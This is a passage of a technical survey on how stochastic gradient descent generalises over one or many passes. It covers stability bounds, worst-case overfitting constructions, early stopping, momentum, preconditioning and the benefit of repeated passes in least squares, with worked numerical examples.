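Zhang and colleagues construct a strongly convex problem on which γ is at least 1/(16μn), which shows that the 1/n rate cannot improve in general. They also note that many losses are not strongly convex on their own, and that a penalty large enough to help can keep the model from fitting the data well.

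For linear models whose inputs are spread out well enough in every direction they span, the expected gap is of order 1/n even with a penalty as small as about 1/n⁴. However, the theorem limits the step size to about half the penalty constant when the inputs have length 1 and β = 1. With 1,000 examples and the smallest penalty, the limit is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is so small that the model hardly trains.

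### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can push the two models apart. Smoothness guarantees only that the gradients differ by at most βΔ_t, so the step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ. For example, the function (w² − 1)² has a peak at 0 with a valley on either side. If two models start just to the left and right of the peak, gradient descent takes one to −1 and the other to 1.

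With a fixed step size, this growth compounds. For β = 10 and η = 0.01, the distance can grow by 10% per step, or by a factor of about 14,000 after 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that no better analysis is possible from smoothness alone by constructing a smooth, non-convex, unbounded loss for which γ grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Hardt and colleagues avoid exponential growth by shrinking the step size like c/t. A difference that enters at step s then grows by a factor of about (T/s)^(βc) by the end of training, which is a power of T instead of an exponential. Ma and colleagues explain that stability bounds for non-convex losses usually assume steps of order 1/t for this reason, since the sum of the step sizes must grow no faster than log T.

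The early steps are still a problem, because they are large and the differences they cause have the most time to grow. Hardt and colleagues handle this with a "burn-in" argument. The probability that SGD has picked the differing example by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, those runs add at most t₀/n to γ. In all other runs, the two models are still identical at step t₀, when the step size has already fallen to c/t₀. Adding up the differences that enter later gives

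γ ≤ t₀/n + [2L²/(β(n − 1))] · (T/t₀)^(βc).   (27)

A longer burn-in raises the first term and lowers the second. Choosing t₀ to balance them gives

γ ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)] · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).   (28)

For n = 50,000, β = 10 and L = 1, the bound is:

| c | βc | 1 pass | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 29 |
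| 10 | 100 | 0.93 | 9.1 | 89 |

The loss cannot exceed 1, so any bound above 1 is vacuous. For c = 0.1 and ten passes, the best burn-in is about 316 steps, and the chance that SGD samples the differing example during those steps is 0.6%. The bound grows with the square root of the number of passes when c = 0.1, and almost in proportion to the number of passes when c = 10.

The step sizes that give the small values in the top row also mean that the model hardly moves after the first pass. With c = 0.1, they add up to about 1.14 over the first pass and only 0.23 over the next nine combined. Ma and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use steps of order 1/t because training is too slow.

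Gradient descent on the whole training set has no burn-in period, because every step uses every example. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses.

Ma and colleagues allow steps of order 1/√t over many passes for some homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights. In such a classifier, only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class, so they measure the loss after rescaling the weights to length 1. When the output scales with the cube of the weights, they show that the weights shrink during training in a way that makes a step of order 1/√t change their direction as a step of order 1/t would. The usual stability argument then applies to the direction.

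Their theorem assumes noisy labels and requires the rescaled training loss to stay above half the lowest possible population risk. It therefore does not cover a network that memorises the noise in its labels.

### Weight decay, clipping and dropout

Several common training techniques reduce one of the constants in these bounds. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ημ before each gradient step. On a convex loss, this has the same effect as a penalty and gives (26). On a non-convex loss, it replaces β with β − μ in (28). For β = 10, c = 0.1 and ten passes, a weight decay of μ = 5 lowers the bound from 0.013 to 0.0016. The common setting of μ = 0.0005 leaves it essentially unchanged.

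Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. It reduces only the factor of L that comes from the size of the updates, although Hardt and colleagues describe it as a limit on L. The loss is as steep as before, so the factor that converts distance into loss stays the same, and halving the longest gradient halves the bound in (23) instead of quartering it. Clipping can also undermine the argument after (21), because shortening two gradients by different amounts can push the models apart on a shared example.

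Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Hardt and colleagues model it as setting random entries of the gradient to zero, which shortens the average update by some factor s and so also reduces the distance between the two runs.

Shorter updates and smaller weights may also slow down the reduction of the training loss, a cost that appears only in the optimisation error.

### Excess risk over many passes

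Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, SGD uses a fixed step size, and the output is the average of the models. The starting point is within R of an empirical risk minimiser. If SGD picks its examples at random, the regret argument applied to the training set bounds the optimisation error by R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. The averaged model has half the stability bound of the last one, ηL²T/n, because later updates affect fewer of the models in the average. Adding these gives

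E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ηL²T/n.   (29)

Training for longer reduces the first term and increases the last. The best fixed step size for k passes is η = R/(L√(nk(1 + 2k))), and the bound is then

E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ (RL/√n) · √(2 + 1/k).   (30)

Excess risk stays of order 1/√n however many passes SGD makes, but only because the step size shrinks as the number of passes grows. For R = L = 1 and n = 10,000:

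| Passes | Best step size | Sum of the steps | Bound with best step size | Bound with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 | 58 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.00069 | 69 | 0.0145 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | 71 | 0.0142 | 1.005 |

The sum of the step sizes barely changes between 10 and 100 passes, because the longer run takes ten times as many steps, each about a tenth as long. If the step size is instead held at 0.01, the bound after 100 passes is no better than the guarantee for the untrained model, whose excess risk is at most RL = 1.

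None of these bounds is lower than the 0.01 that online-to-batch conversion gives for one pass. The analysis therefore shows that extra passes can be safe, but not that they help. Hardt and colleagues point out that their bound compares the model with the expected lowest training loss instead of F(w⋆), so it may be better than the one-pass bound on some problems.

### Early stopping

Bound (29) also explains early stopping, which means ending training before the training loss has reached its minimum. Fix the step size and ask how long to train. The terms that depend on T are equal when

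T = R√n/(√2 · ηL).   (31)

For R = L = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.001, the bound is smallest after about 70,700 steps, or seven passes, when it is 0.015. It is 0.052 after one pass, mostly because the training loss may still be high, and 0.052 again after 50 passes, because the model may depend too much on individual examples. Halving the step size doubles the number of passes that minimises the bound.

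The total step length ηT plays a role similar to that of 1/λ in regularised minimisation. According to *Convex SGD* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2024), Rosasco and Villa made this comparison for linear models in 2015.

Engineers usually monitor the loss on held-out examples and stop when it no longer improves, since they rarely know R or L and so can't calculate a stopping time from a formula like (31). The formula also comes from an upper bound, so the best stopping time can be much later. On a strongly convex loss, for example, γ stops growing, and (26) gives no reason to stop.

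### Replacing the worst-case constants

The constants L and β describe the steepest and most sharply curved points of the loss, even if SGD never goes near those points. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, partly replace these constants with quantities that depend on the data and the starting point. This improves the constants, but the analysis covers at most one pass over shuffled data, so it does not apply when SGD reuses examples.

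For convex losses and steps of order 1/√t, (23) gives a gap of order √T/n. The bound of Kuzborskij and Lampert has one term of order T^(1/4)/n times the square root of the starting model's excess risk, and another of order √T/n times the standard deviation of the gradients. Without gradient noise, one pass over 10,000 examples would give a bound of order 0.001 instead of 0.01, leaving out constants. A good starting model lowers the bound further.

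For non-convex losses, they replace β in the exponent of (28) with a quantity that depends mainly on the average curvature at the starting point. In a test on a small network with 18,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, their bound was roughly ten times smaller than that of Hardt and colleagues. They estimated β for this network as about 1,692, far above the value of 10 in the table above. To keep βc = 1, the step size would have to be 0.0006 at the first step and 0.0000006 at the thousandth.

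For least squares, where the loss is the squared error of a linear model, L is infinite unless the parameters stay in a bounded set. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, remove L altogether for non-negative, smooth losses. Let ε² be the average squared distance that the model moves when one training example changes. Then

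E[generalisation gap] ≤ βε²/2 + ε · √(2β · E[F_S(ŵ)]).   (32)

With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the expected gap is at most about 0.01 for a model with a training loss of 0.5, and at most 0.00005 for a model with zero training loss. The second bound is smaller because a smooth, nonnegative loss has small gradients wherever its value is small.

The same property also helps bound ε. The updates that drive two runs apart are short when the training loss is low, so Lei and Ying's bound on ε contains the training losses during the run instead of L. They conclude that good optimisation helps generalisation. This is true only within limits, because ε still depends on the step sizes and the number of steps. When some model has almost no population risk, they get an excess risk of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. They also extend their results to non-smooth losses, where the argument after (21) fails and SGD is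 much less stable.

### A convex bound that stops growing

Hendrickx and Olshevsky wanted a bound for convex losses that stays finite however long SGD runs, since practitioners often don't stop early. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues rules out a proof by uniform stability, so Hendrickx and Olshevsky changed all the training examples at once, rather than just one, and analysed SGD as gradient descent with perturbed gradients.

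They assume that the loss is convex and β-smooth and that SGD projects its parameters onto a bounded set of radius R. With d parameters, the expected gap is at most the standard bound on the optimisation error plus a term of order

(σR + βR²√d)/√n,

where σ measures how much the gradient varies between examples at the best model. The optimisation term shrinks as training continues, provided the step sizes follow a usual schedule such as 1/√t, and the other term does not depend on T.

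The coin example shows why it matters whether w is bounded. If w can be any number, the expected gap for a fair coin is ηk, which grows without limit as the number of passes increases. If w must lie between −1 and 1, the gap after any number of passes is at most the distance between the average toss and zero, which averages about 0.008 for 10,000 tosses.

The weakness of this bound is the factor √d. For β = R = 1 and n = 10,000, the term βR²√d/√n is 0.01 with one parameter and 10 with a million parameters, ignoring constants. Hendrickx and Olshevsky show that some dependence on the number of parameters is unavoidable under their assumptions, but they leave open whether √(d/n) is the best possible rate. The bound (24) has no such factor, so it can be much smaller for a large model trained for a few passes with small steps.

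### Momentum and preconditioning

Hardt and colleagues left momentum as an open question, suspecting that it might speed up training but harm generalisation. With momentum, SGD moves along a running sum of past gradients,

m_t = θm_{t−1} + g_t,  w_{t+1} = w_t − ηm_t,

where θ is often 0.9. Each gradient then goes on affecting later steps, and its total effect is 1/(1 − θ) times that of a single step, or ten times for θ = 0.9. A differing example could therefore drive two runs apart much faster.

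Lei and colleagues show that, on smooth, convex losses, momentum with any fixed θ below 1 worsens the bound on averaged parameter stability by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^(3/2), which is about 32 for θ = 0.9 and 1,000 for θ = 0.99. This factor does not grow with the number of passes. With suitable step sizes, the excess risk still has the optimal order of 1/√n, and the proof does not assume a Lipschitz condition. The result covers both this form of momentum and Nesterov's version, which computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current model.

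Attia and Koren had earlier found that the uniform stability parameter of Nesterov's method can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lei and colleagues instead keep θ fixed and average over training sets in their bound.

Preconditioned SGD multiplies each gradient by a matrix P, so that it can take larger steps in some directions than in others. Adam does something similar, but its P changes during training. Vary, Farghly, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, analyse a fixed P over many passes. For strongly convex losses and some non-convex ones, their analysis removes the one-pass limit of Kuzborskij's 2017 result.

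Their bound depends on two matrices besides P. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and Σ describes how much the gradients vary between examples. For strongly convex losses and steps of order 1/t, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times

[1/λ_min(PH)] · [tr(PHPΣ)/T + tr(PΣ) · (1/√(nT) + 1/n)],   (33)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue. More passes make the terms that contain T smaller and leave tr(PΣ)/n unchanged, so nothing in this bound grows with the number of passes.

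The choice of preconditioner P can matter more than the number of passes. Suppose a model has two parameters, with loss curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and gradient variances of 1 and 0.01. For plain SGD, P is the identity matrix, and the factor tr(PΣ)/λ_min(PH) that multiplies 1/n is 1.01/0.01 = 101. If P is the inverse of H, the factor is 2. A badly chosen P can make the factor arbitrarily large. Vary and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a single pass, which shows that a poor P raises the actual excess risk as well as the upper bound.

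## What happens to test loss after the first pass in the worst case?

In the worst case, a second pass raises SGD's excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant that more data does not reduce. The setting is stochastic convex optimisation, in which the examples are independent, the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz, and the parameters stay in a ball of radius R. Under these assumptions, one pass guarantees an expected excess risk of at most RL/√n. The loss can have corners, as the hinge loss does, whereas the last section's bounds for repeated passes required it to be smooth.

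### Why corners make SGD less stable

For smooth, convex losses, a small enough step on a shared example never pushes two models apart, but it can if the loss has a corner. For example, suppose the loss is |w| and the two models are at 0.001 and −0.001. The slope is 1 above zero and −1 below it, so a step of size 0.01 moves the models to −0.009 and 0.009, and the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. With a single parameter the growth stops there, because the next step returns both models to where they started. When there are many parameters, the distance can keep growing because each step can separate the models in a new direction.

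Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far this can go. In (21), the inner product is never negative if the loss is convex, and two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L. A step on a shared example therefore gives

Δ_{t+1}² ≤ Δ_t² + 4η²L².   (34)

The squared distance grows by at most 4η²L² per step, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL√T in T steps. Steps on the differing example add a term proportional to ηT/n, as they did for smooth losses. Altogether,

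γ ≤ 4L²(η√T + ηT/n).   (35)

This bound is vacuous for the usual one-pass step size. With R = L = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, one pass gives γ ≤ 4.04, but the losses of two models in the ball can differ by at most 2. The smooth bound (24) gives 0.02.

Bassily and colleagues also construct an example in which the distance grows like η√T, so the new term is not an artefact of the proof. SGD starts at zero. In the first dataset, the loss on every example is the largest coordinate of w minus a tiny margin, or zero if that is negative, so SGD never moves. The second dataset replaces one of these examples with one whose loss has a very gentle slope, so that a step on it lifts every coordinate just above the margin. Each step after that lowers a different coordinate by η, which makes it negative. After 10,000 such steps with η = 0.01, there are 10,000 coordinates at −0.01, and the model is 0.01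 · √10,000 = 1 away from the one that never moved.

Much smaller steps restore stability but require a much longer run. Bassily and colleagues add the optimisation error to (35) and choose n² steps of size R/(4Ln^1.5), which gives an expected excess risk of at most about 4RL/√n. For R = L = 1 and n = 10,000, the run takes 10,000 passes with a step size of 0.00000025, and the bound is 0.04, four times the one-pass guarantee. Other step sizes can't make this argument work with far fewer steps. Keeping the optimisation error at order 1/√n requires ηT to be at least of order √n, while stability requires η√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that T must be at least of order n².

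### A first pass that leaves the training loss high

The one-pass guarantee (9) does not depend on stability, so it still holds for losses with corners. However, in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) construct a convex problem on which one-pass SGD has the optimal rate of excess risk, but its training loss stays above the minimum by a constant, and the model does better on new examples than on the ones it was trained on.

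In this problem, each example marks a few coordinates of w at random, each with a very small probability. The main part of the loss is the length of w, counting only the marked coordinates. A new example is very unlikely to mark a coordinate that matters, so every model has a population risk close to zero. The model w = 0 also has a training loss of zero.

A second part of the loss makes SGD move, at step t, a coordinate that all t − 1 earlier examples happen to have marked. Such a coordinate almost certainly exists because the model has so many coordinates. The move raises the loss on every earlier example, and no later step reverses it because later examples almost certainly don't mark that coordinate.

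At the end of the first pass, the loss on example i comes from the n − i coordinates that SGD moved after using it, so it is about η√(n − i). With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the loss is about 1 on the first example and 0.5 on example 7,500. The average over the training set is about 0.67.

The losses in the regret sum are much lower. When SGD reaches an example, it has not yet moved any of the coordinates that the example marks, so its loss is close to zero. By (6), the population risk is then close to zero too.

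In the earlier decomposition, this model has a generalisation gap of about −0.67 and an optimisation error of about 0.67, which cancel. A bound that adds the training loss to the size of the gap gives about 1.33 for a model whose population risk is almost zero. Stability can't explain the good performance either. By (16), the expected gap equals the average effect of replacing one training example, so SGD is not stable on this problem even in the weak, averaged sense. Uniform convergence can't explain it because the training loss is far from the population risk for the model that SGD outputs. Of the arguments covered so far, only online-to-batch conversion explains why SGD succeeds.

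After one pass on convex losses, the expected training loss can be far above the expected population risk, but the population risk exceeds the training loss by at most order 1/√n in expectation. Koren and colleagues prove this by showing that no model's training loss is, on average, much lower than that of w⋆. This follows because the regularised minimiser from the section on stability has a population risk of at least F(w⋆), a small expected gap, and a training loss close to the minimum. With the constants in (19), the lowest training loss is on average at most 2RL/√n below F(w⋆). Adding the one-pass excess risk of RL/√n gives a bound of 3RL/√n, or 0.03 for R = L = 1 and n = 10,000. If the average of the losses is convex but the individual losses are not, the population risk can exceed the training loss by a positive constant.

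Adding a penalty to make the loss λ-strongly convex doesn't help, because with the usual step sizes the gap can still be of order 1/(λ√n). Reducing it to 1/√n requires a λ of about 1, which is strong enough to ruin the population risk.

The number of parameters in this construction is exponential in n. Vansover-Hager and colleagues give a construction with only about 1,424 n log n parameters, or roughly 131 million for 10,000 examples. They note that no construction of this kind could have far fewer parameters than examples, because training loss and population risk would then be close for every model.

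### The second pass

Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that, from the end of the second pass up to n passes, the worst-case excess risk of SGD is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T,   (36)

capped at a constant. The upper bound comes from stability and holds for convex, Lipschitz losses on a bounded set when SGD shuffles once or before every pass. The lower bound comes from a particular problem, which defeats SGD for any order of the examples within each pass and for whichever subgradients SGD uses at corners. It applies to the last model and also to the average of all the models.

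The table compares one and two passes for n = 10,000 and R = L = 1. All constants are set to 1, so the figures are only illustrative. The one-pass column uses 1/(ηn) + η, which has the same form as the regret bound.

| Step size η | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 (capped) |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.0006 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.51 |

The best step size for one pass, 0.01, gives the worst bound of the four for two passes. With a step size of 0.0001, the second pass lowers the bound, because a single pass with such small steps hardly trains the model. The best two-pass bound, 0.17, is still more than eight times the best one-pass bound. For k passes, the best step size gives a bound of 2/(kn)^(1/4), which is 0.06 for 100 passes. The bound returns to order 1/√n only at about n passes.

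The result depends on the loss having corners. For a smooth, convex loss and a step size of at most 2/β, bound (29) with η = 0.01 gives 0.0275 after two passes. Rounding off the corners of the bad problem would make it smooth, but β would be so large that 0.01 would far exceed 2/β.

Burla and Livni argue that examples with unbounded parameters, such as the coin in the last section, show only that learning is ill-posed when losses can be arbitrarily large. In Vansover-Hager and colleagues' problem, the parameters stay in the unit ball, where one pass provably works.

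### How the second pass goes wrong

The construction needs a model that fits the training set as well as possible but does badly on new data. It uses a function that Feldman introduced in 2016. The function is built from at least 2^n unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 5/7. Each example is a random subset of these vectors, containing each one with probability 1/2. The loss of w on an example is the larger of 5/7 and the largest inner product of w with any vector in the subset.

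If w is one of the directions, u, its loss is 1 on examples that contain u and 5/7 on the others. Any particular u is absent from all n training examples with probability 1/2^n, but there are at least 2^n directions, so at least one is absent from all of them with probability at least 63%. That direction has a training loss of 5/7, the lowest possible. Half of all new examples contain it, so its population risk is 6/7 and its excess risk is 1/7. This many directions fit in a space whose dimension is proportional to n.

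A bad minimiser is not enough to make SGD fail, because the model w = 0 also has a loss of 5/7 on every example, and SGD would start there and never move. The rest of the construction takes SGD from zero to the bad direction:

1. During the first pass, the main parameters stay at zero. An extra term in the loss makes minute changes to one additional parameter, and these changes record which examples SGD has used.
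2. At the end of the pass, this record determines which directions are absent from the whole training set. The loss function contains a rule that picks one of them, u.
3. From the second pass on, another term in the loss supplies the steps. It has a corner at zero, where many different gradients are possible, and the record determines which one SGD gets. Each step raises a new group of the coordinates in which u is positive.

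Each of these steps has length η and is at right angles to the ones before it. With η = 1/√n, a pass of n steps therefore moves the iterate a distance of about 1 towards u. The training gradients don't correct this movement, because no training example contains u. About half of new examples do contain it, so the population risk rises by a constant.

If there are more steps than coordinates, SGD runs out of new coordinates to raise, so for longer runs the construction uses an idea of Livni's. When two neighbouring coordinates have the same positive value, a step raises one and lowers the other, so the coordinates gradually form a staircase. With d coordinates, this can continue for about d³ steps, and the distance from zero keeps growing like η√T.

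None of this is possible during the first pass. A direction absent from all the examples so far still has a 50% chance of being in the next one, so those examples don't determine which directions the whole training set will miss. A loss function that led SGD to a bad model during the first pass would contradict the one-pass guarantee.

### Drawing examples at random with replacement

The freshness equation (6) is not exact if SGD picks examples at random, but Koren and colleagues show that this does little harm in the first n steps. SGD has made t − 1 draws before step t, so the chance that the next example is new is at least 1 − (t − 1)/n. When the example is a repeat, the learner's loss may be misleadingly low, but not by much, because no model can fit the examples seen so far much better than w⋆ does. After n steps, an average that gives later models less weight has an expected excess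 risk of at most 20RL/√n. This bound has the optimal order, although it is 20 times the guarantee for fresh examples.

This version of SGD also has a small generalisation gap, of order 1/√n, and a low training loss. One shuffled pass may have neither, even though it uses every example exactly once. Without smoothness, shuffling can make the training loss fall more slowly. After k shuffled passes, the optimisation error can be of order 1/(n^(1/4) k^(3/4)), while drawing with replacement guarantees order 1/√(nk). For one pass over 10,000 examples, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

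Drawing examples at random with replacement only delays the overfitting. Vansover-Hager and colleagues' construction works only once SGD has seen the whole training set, which takes about n ln n draws, or 92,000 for n = 10,000. Their lower bound applies from twice that many draws, or about 18 passes. From then on, the worst-case excess risk is again of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, although the theorem guarantees this with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2.

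### Gradient descent on the whole training set

Full-batch gradient descent has no equivalent of SGD's safe first pass, because even its first step depends on the whole training set. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) proved in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* that gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee an excess risk of ε, compared with 1/ε² for SGD. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. With 10,000 training examples, each step of gradient descent computes 10,000 gradients, so the total is a trillion gradients, compared with 10,000 for SGD.

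Their proof combines two constructions, neither of which is enough alone. In the first, from Bassily, a tiny change to the data moves the parameters far, but every model that gradient descent reaches still does well on new data, so instability doesn't by itself cause overfitting. In the second, each example marks each coordinate with probability 1/2, and w has a positive loss only if it is non-zero in a marked coordinate. If there are enough coordinates, some are unmarked in every training example. Moving w along one of these leaves the training loss unchanged and raises the loss on half of new examples. But gradient descent starts at zero, where the training loss is already minimal, so it never moves in these directions.

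Amir and colleagues connect the two by adding a very small linear term to each example's loss. This term pushes unmarked coordinates up slightly and marked coordinates down much more strongly, so its average over the training set pushes up only the coordinates that no training example marks. The first step of gradient descent therefore lifts exactly these bad coordinates above zero. The corner from Bassily's example then moves them one per step, each by η.

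They also tried adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. In the section on stability, the exact minimiser of the penalised training loss had an excess risk of at most 0.02 with λ = 0.02 and n = 10,000. Gradient descent only approaches that minimiser, and after T steps its excess risk can be of order 1/(λ√T) + λ. With constants of 1, this expression is 0.52 after 10,000 steps and 0.025 after 100 million. An excess risk of ε requires bringing the penalised training loss to within order ε² of its minimum. Their result covers one common schedule of step sizes, and they leave open whether another method could reach that accuracy in 1/ε² steps.

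This construction needs a number of parameters exponential in n. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced that to a number proportional to n. With d parameters, the usual step size of order 1/√T and at most about n^1.5 steps, the worst-case excess risk of gradient descent is of order d/n + 1/√n. The worst case over all methods that minimise the training loss is of the same order, so on the hardest problems gradient descent is no better than picking an arbitrary minimiser. With constants of 1 and n = 10,000, the expression is 0.02 for 100 parameters, 0.51 for 5,000 and 1.01 for 10,000. The one-pass guarantee for SGD is 0.01 in all three cases.

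### When every model that fits well does badly

In the constructions so far, the training loss has both good and bad minimisers, and the algorithm ends up at a bad one. Burla and Livni (2026) constructed a problem with six times as many parameters as examples in which, with probability at least 1/2, every minimiser has constant excess risk, as does every other model whose training loss is within order 1/n^1.5 of the minimum. For n = 10,000, this covers every model within about one millionth of the lowest training loss, ignoring constants.

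Their problem has 2n possible examples, and the sample consists of n random draws, so at least half of the possible examples never appear in it. Burla and Livni split the parameters into a message and a code. A linear term in the loss pulls the message towards a vector that lists the examples in the sample. A further convex term lowers the loss when the code points in the bad direction for the sample that the message describes. This direction doesn't raise the loss on any example in the sample but raises it on every example outside it. The training loss therefore has a single minimiser, in which the code points in the bad direction for the actual sample. The linear term can't pull the parameters directly in a bad direction, because the average of linear losses over the sample is always close to their average over all the data.

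A popular explanation of why large models work, which Chiang and colleagues have suggested and Burla and Livni cite, is that a typical model that fits the training data may already do well on new data, whichever algorithm finds it. In Burla and Livni's problem, a random choice among the models that fit almost perfectly is certain to do badly on new data. One-pass SGD and regularised minimisation still succeed there, as they do on every convex, Lipschitz problem, without fitting the training set that closely.

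The result also shows that very small steps do not make long runs of gradient descent safe in the worst case. Burla and Livni prove that the excess risk can be of order √(ηT/n^1.5) once the total step length ηT is larger than √n, even though the η√T term in bound (35) shrinks with the step size when ηT is fixed. For n = 10,000 and ηT = 1,000, this lower bound is of order 0.03, while the upper bound from stability is 0.1 plus the η√T term. At ηT = 1,000,000 the lower bound reaches a constant. Earlier lower bounds of this type required a run exponentially long in n.

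### How far the worst case is from ordinary problems

The constructions behind these theorems have several features that ordinary training lacks.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues choose a loss function to suit n, η and T, much as the counterexamples to Adam depend on Adam's settings. An engineer instead starts with a problem and tunes the settings to it.

The record of the training set also requires unlimited precision. At each point in the first pass, it has to distinguish every possible set of directions that may have appeared so far. With 100 examples there are at least 2^100 directions, so a single parameter would have to store about 10^30 yes-or-no answers. Rounding on an ordinary computer would destroy the record, so this particular loss function would not cause overfitting in practice, though the argument could perhaps be adapted to use a smaller record.

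SGD also has to start exactly at zero. Bassily and colleagues point out that a random starting point would keep SGD away from the corner in their stability example, and they leave open whether another example would work with a random start.

The constants in the proof by Vansover-Hager and colleagues are also small, giving an excess risk of at least about 0.003 after two passes with η = 1/√n. For the same loss and step size, the one-pass guarantee is 8.5/√n, which is 0.085 for 10,000 examples and falls below 0.003 only when n is in the millions. The construction has more than 500 parameters per example, or about 5 million for 10,000 examples. The true effect may be far larger than the proven one, since researchers rarely try to get good constants in proofs of this kind.

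Restricting the class of problems can remove the difficulty. In a generalised linear problem, the loss on each example depends on w only through a single linear function of w, as with a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) shows that on such problems, even when the loss has a corner as the hinge loss does, gradient descent with early stopping needs only about 1/ε² steps and 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, with no penalty or projection. For linear prediction, gradient descent therefore no longer needs the 1/ε⁴ steps that separated it from SGD. Extra passes also help on some problems, which a worst-case analysis over all problems can't show.

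Worst-case results rule out certain explanations of why SGD generalises. SGD's one-pass guarantee holds for every convex, Lipschitz problem, including Burla and Livni's, so it can't rest on a general property of models that fit the training data. Burla and Livni say they study the worst case for this reason, and acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish what happens in most convex problems.

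### What remains open

Bound (36) applies from the end of the second pass, so it doesn't describe how quickly test loss rises within it. During that pass, regret analysis no longer applies and the stability bound is still vacuous for the usual step size. Vansover-Hager and colleagues expect that analysing this stage will take more refined techniques.

They also ask whether SGD can overfit in this way when training loss and population risk are close for every model, as they are for linear predictors of bounded size. Their proof relies on a large gap between the two. Such a gap isn't obviously necessary, since Koren and colleagues give an example where the gap and the excess risk behave very differently.

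For gradient descent, Livni asks whether smaller, more stable steps would beat the d/n rate when there are fewer parameters than examples. A related question is whether some choice of η and T could do well with any number of parameters even when ηT/n is not small. Stability would then give no guarantee, but instability alone does not imply overfitting. For near-minimisers, the question is open when the allowed gap from the lowest training loss is between 1/n^1.5 and 1/√n (about 0.000001 to 0.01 for n = 10,000). Every problem has a model within order 1/√n of the lowest training loss that does well on new data, such as the regularised minimiser. Nobody knows whether there is a problem where every model within, say, 1/n of the minimum fails.

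The lower bounds for overfitting in a bounded set all use losses with corners, and Burla and Livni state that theirs do not apply to smooth losses. For smooth losses, stability guarantees a small generalisation gap when ηT/n is small. When ηT/n is large, the stability bound is vacuous, but none of these constructions shows that SGD or gradient descent would do badly.

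## When do extra passes improve test loss?

Extra passes improve test loss when the first pass leaves much of the information in the training set unused. One pass is optimal in the worst case, but on a particular problem its test loss can be well above the best achievable with the same data.

### Flat directions and noisy steps

Least squares, where the loss is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², shows how extra passes can help. In a direction where the population risk has curvature λ, a step multiplies the model's distance from the best model by 1 − ηλ on average. With η = 0.03, a pass over 10,000 examples removes 95% of the distance where λ = 0.01, but only 26% where λ = 0.001. Larger steps would reduce the distance faster in low-curvature directions, but they would also add more noise from the labels.

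Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, worked out this balance for k shuffled passes with a fixed step size. The excess risk of the last model is roughly

½λ_min θ² · e^(−2λ_min ηkn) + ησ² tr(H)/4 + σ²d/(2n),   (37)

where λ_min is the smallest curvature, θ is the starting distance from the best model in that direction, σ² is the variance of the label noise and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. The first term is the distance still to cover, and the second is the noise of individual steps. The third comes from the luck of the sample. It appears in full only after many passes, and further training can't remove it.

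Suppose there are two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.01, σ = 1, n = 10,000, and SGD starts at a distance of 10 in the flat direction. Their full approximation, of which (37) gives the main terms, yields:

| Passes | Best step size | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.0089 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.00053 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |

A single pass needs large steps to cross the flat direction, and the noise of those steps accounts for most of the 0.0089. More passes cover the same distance with smaller steps. The last row is close to σ²d/(2n), the statistical optimum.

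Yan and colleagues define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for one pass to match k passes. They prove this rate is close to k when k is much smaller than log n, and levels off at tr(H)/(4λ_min d) · log n when k is much larger. The useful number of passes therefore grows slowly with the size of the dataset. In simulations with 100 parameters, the reuse rate rose with log n and then levelled off near k.

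The theorem assumes bounded inputs, independent label noise, positive curvature in every direction and a tuned but constant step size. It also limits k to order n^0.1, which exceeds log n only for n above about 10^15 (taking the constant as 1). The theorem therefore establishes the levelling-off only in the limit of very large datasets.

With step sizes that shrink during training, the gain from extra passes depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For a family of polynomially decaying schedules, Yan and colleagues show that excess risk is at least order κσ²d/n after one pass, but reaches σ²d/(2n) with unlimited passes.

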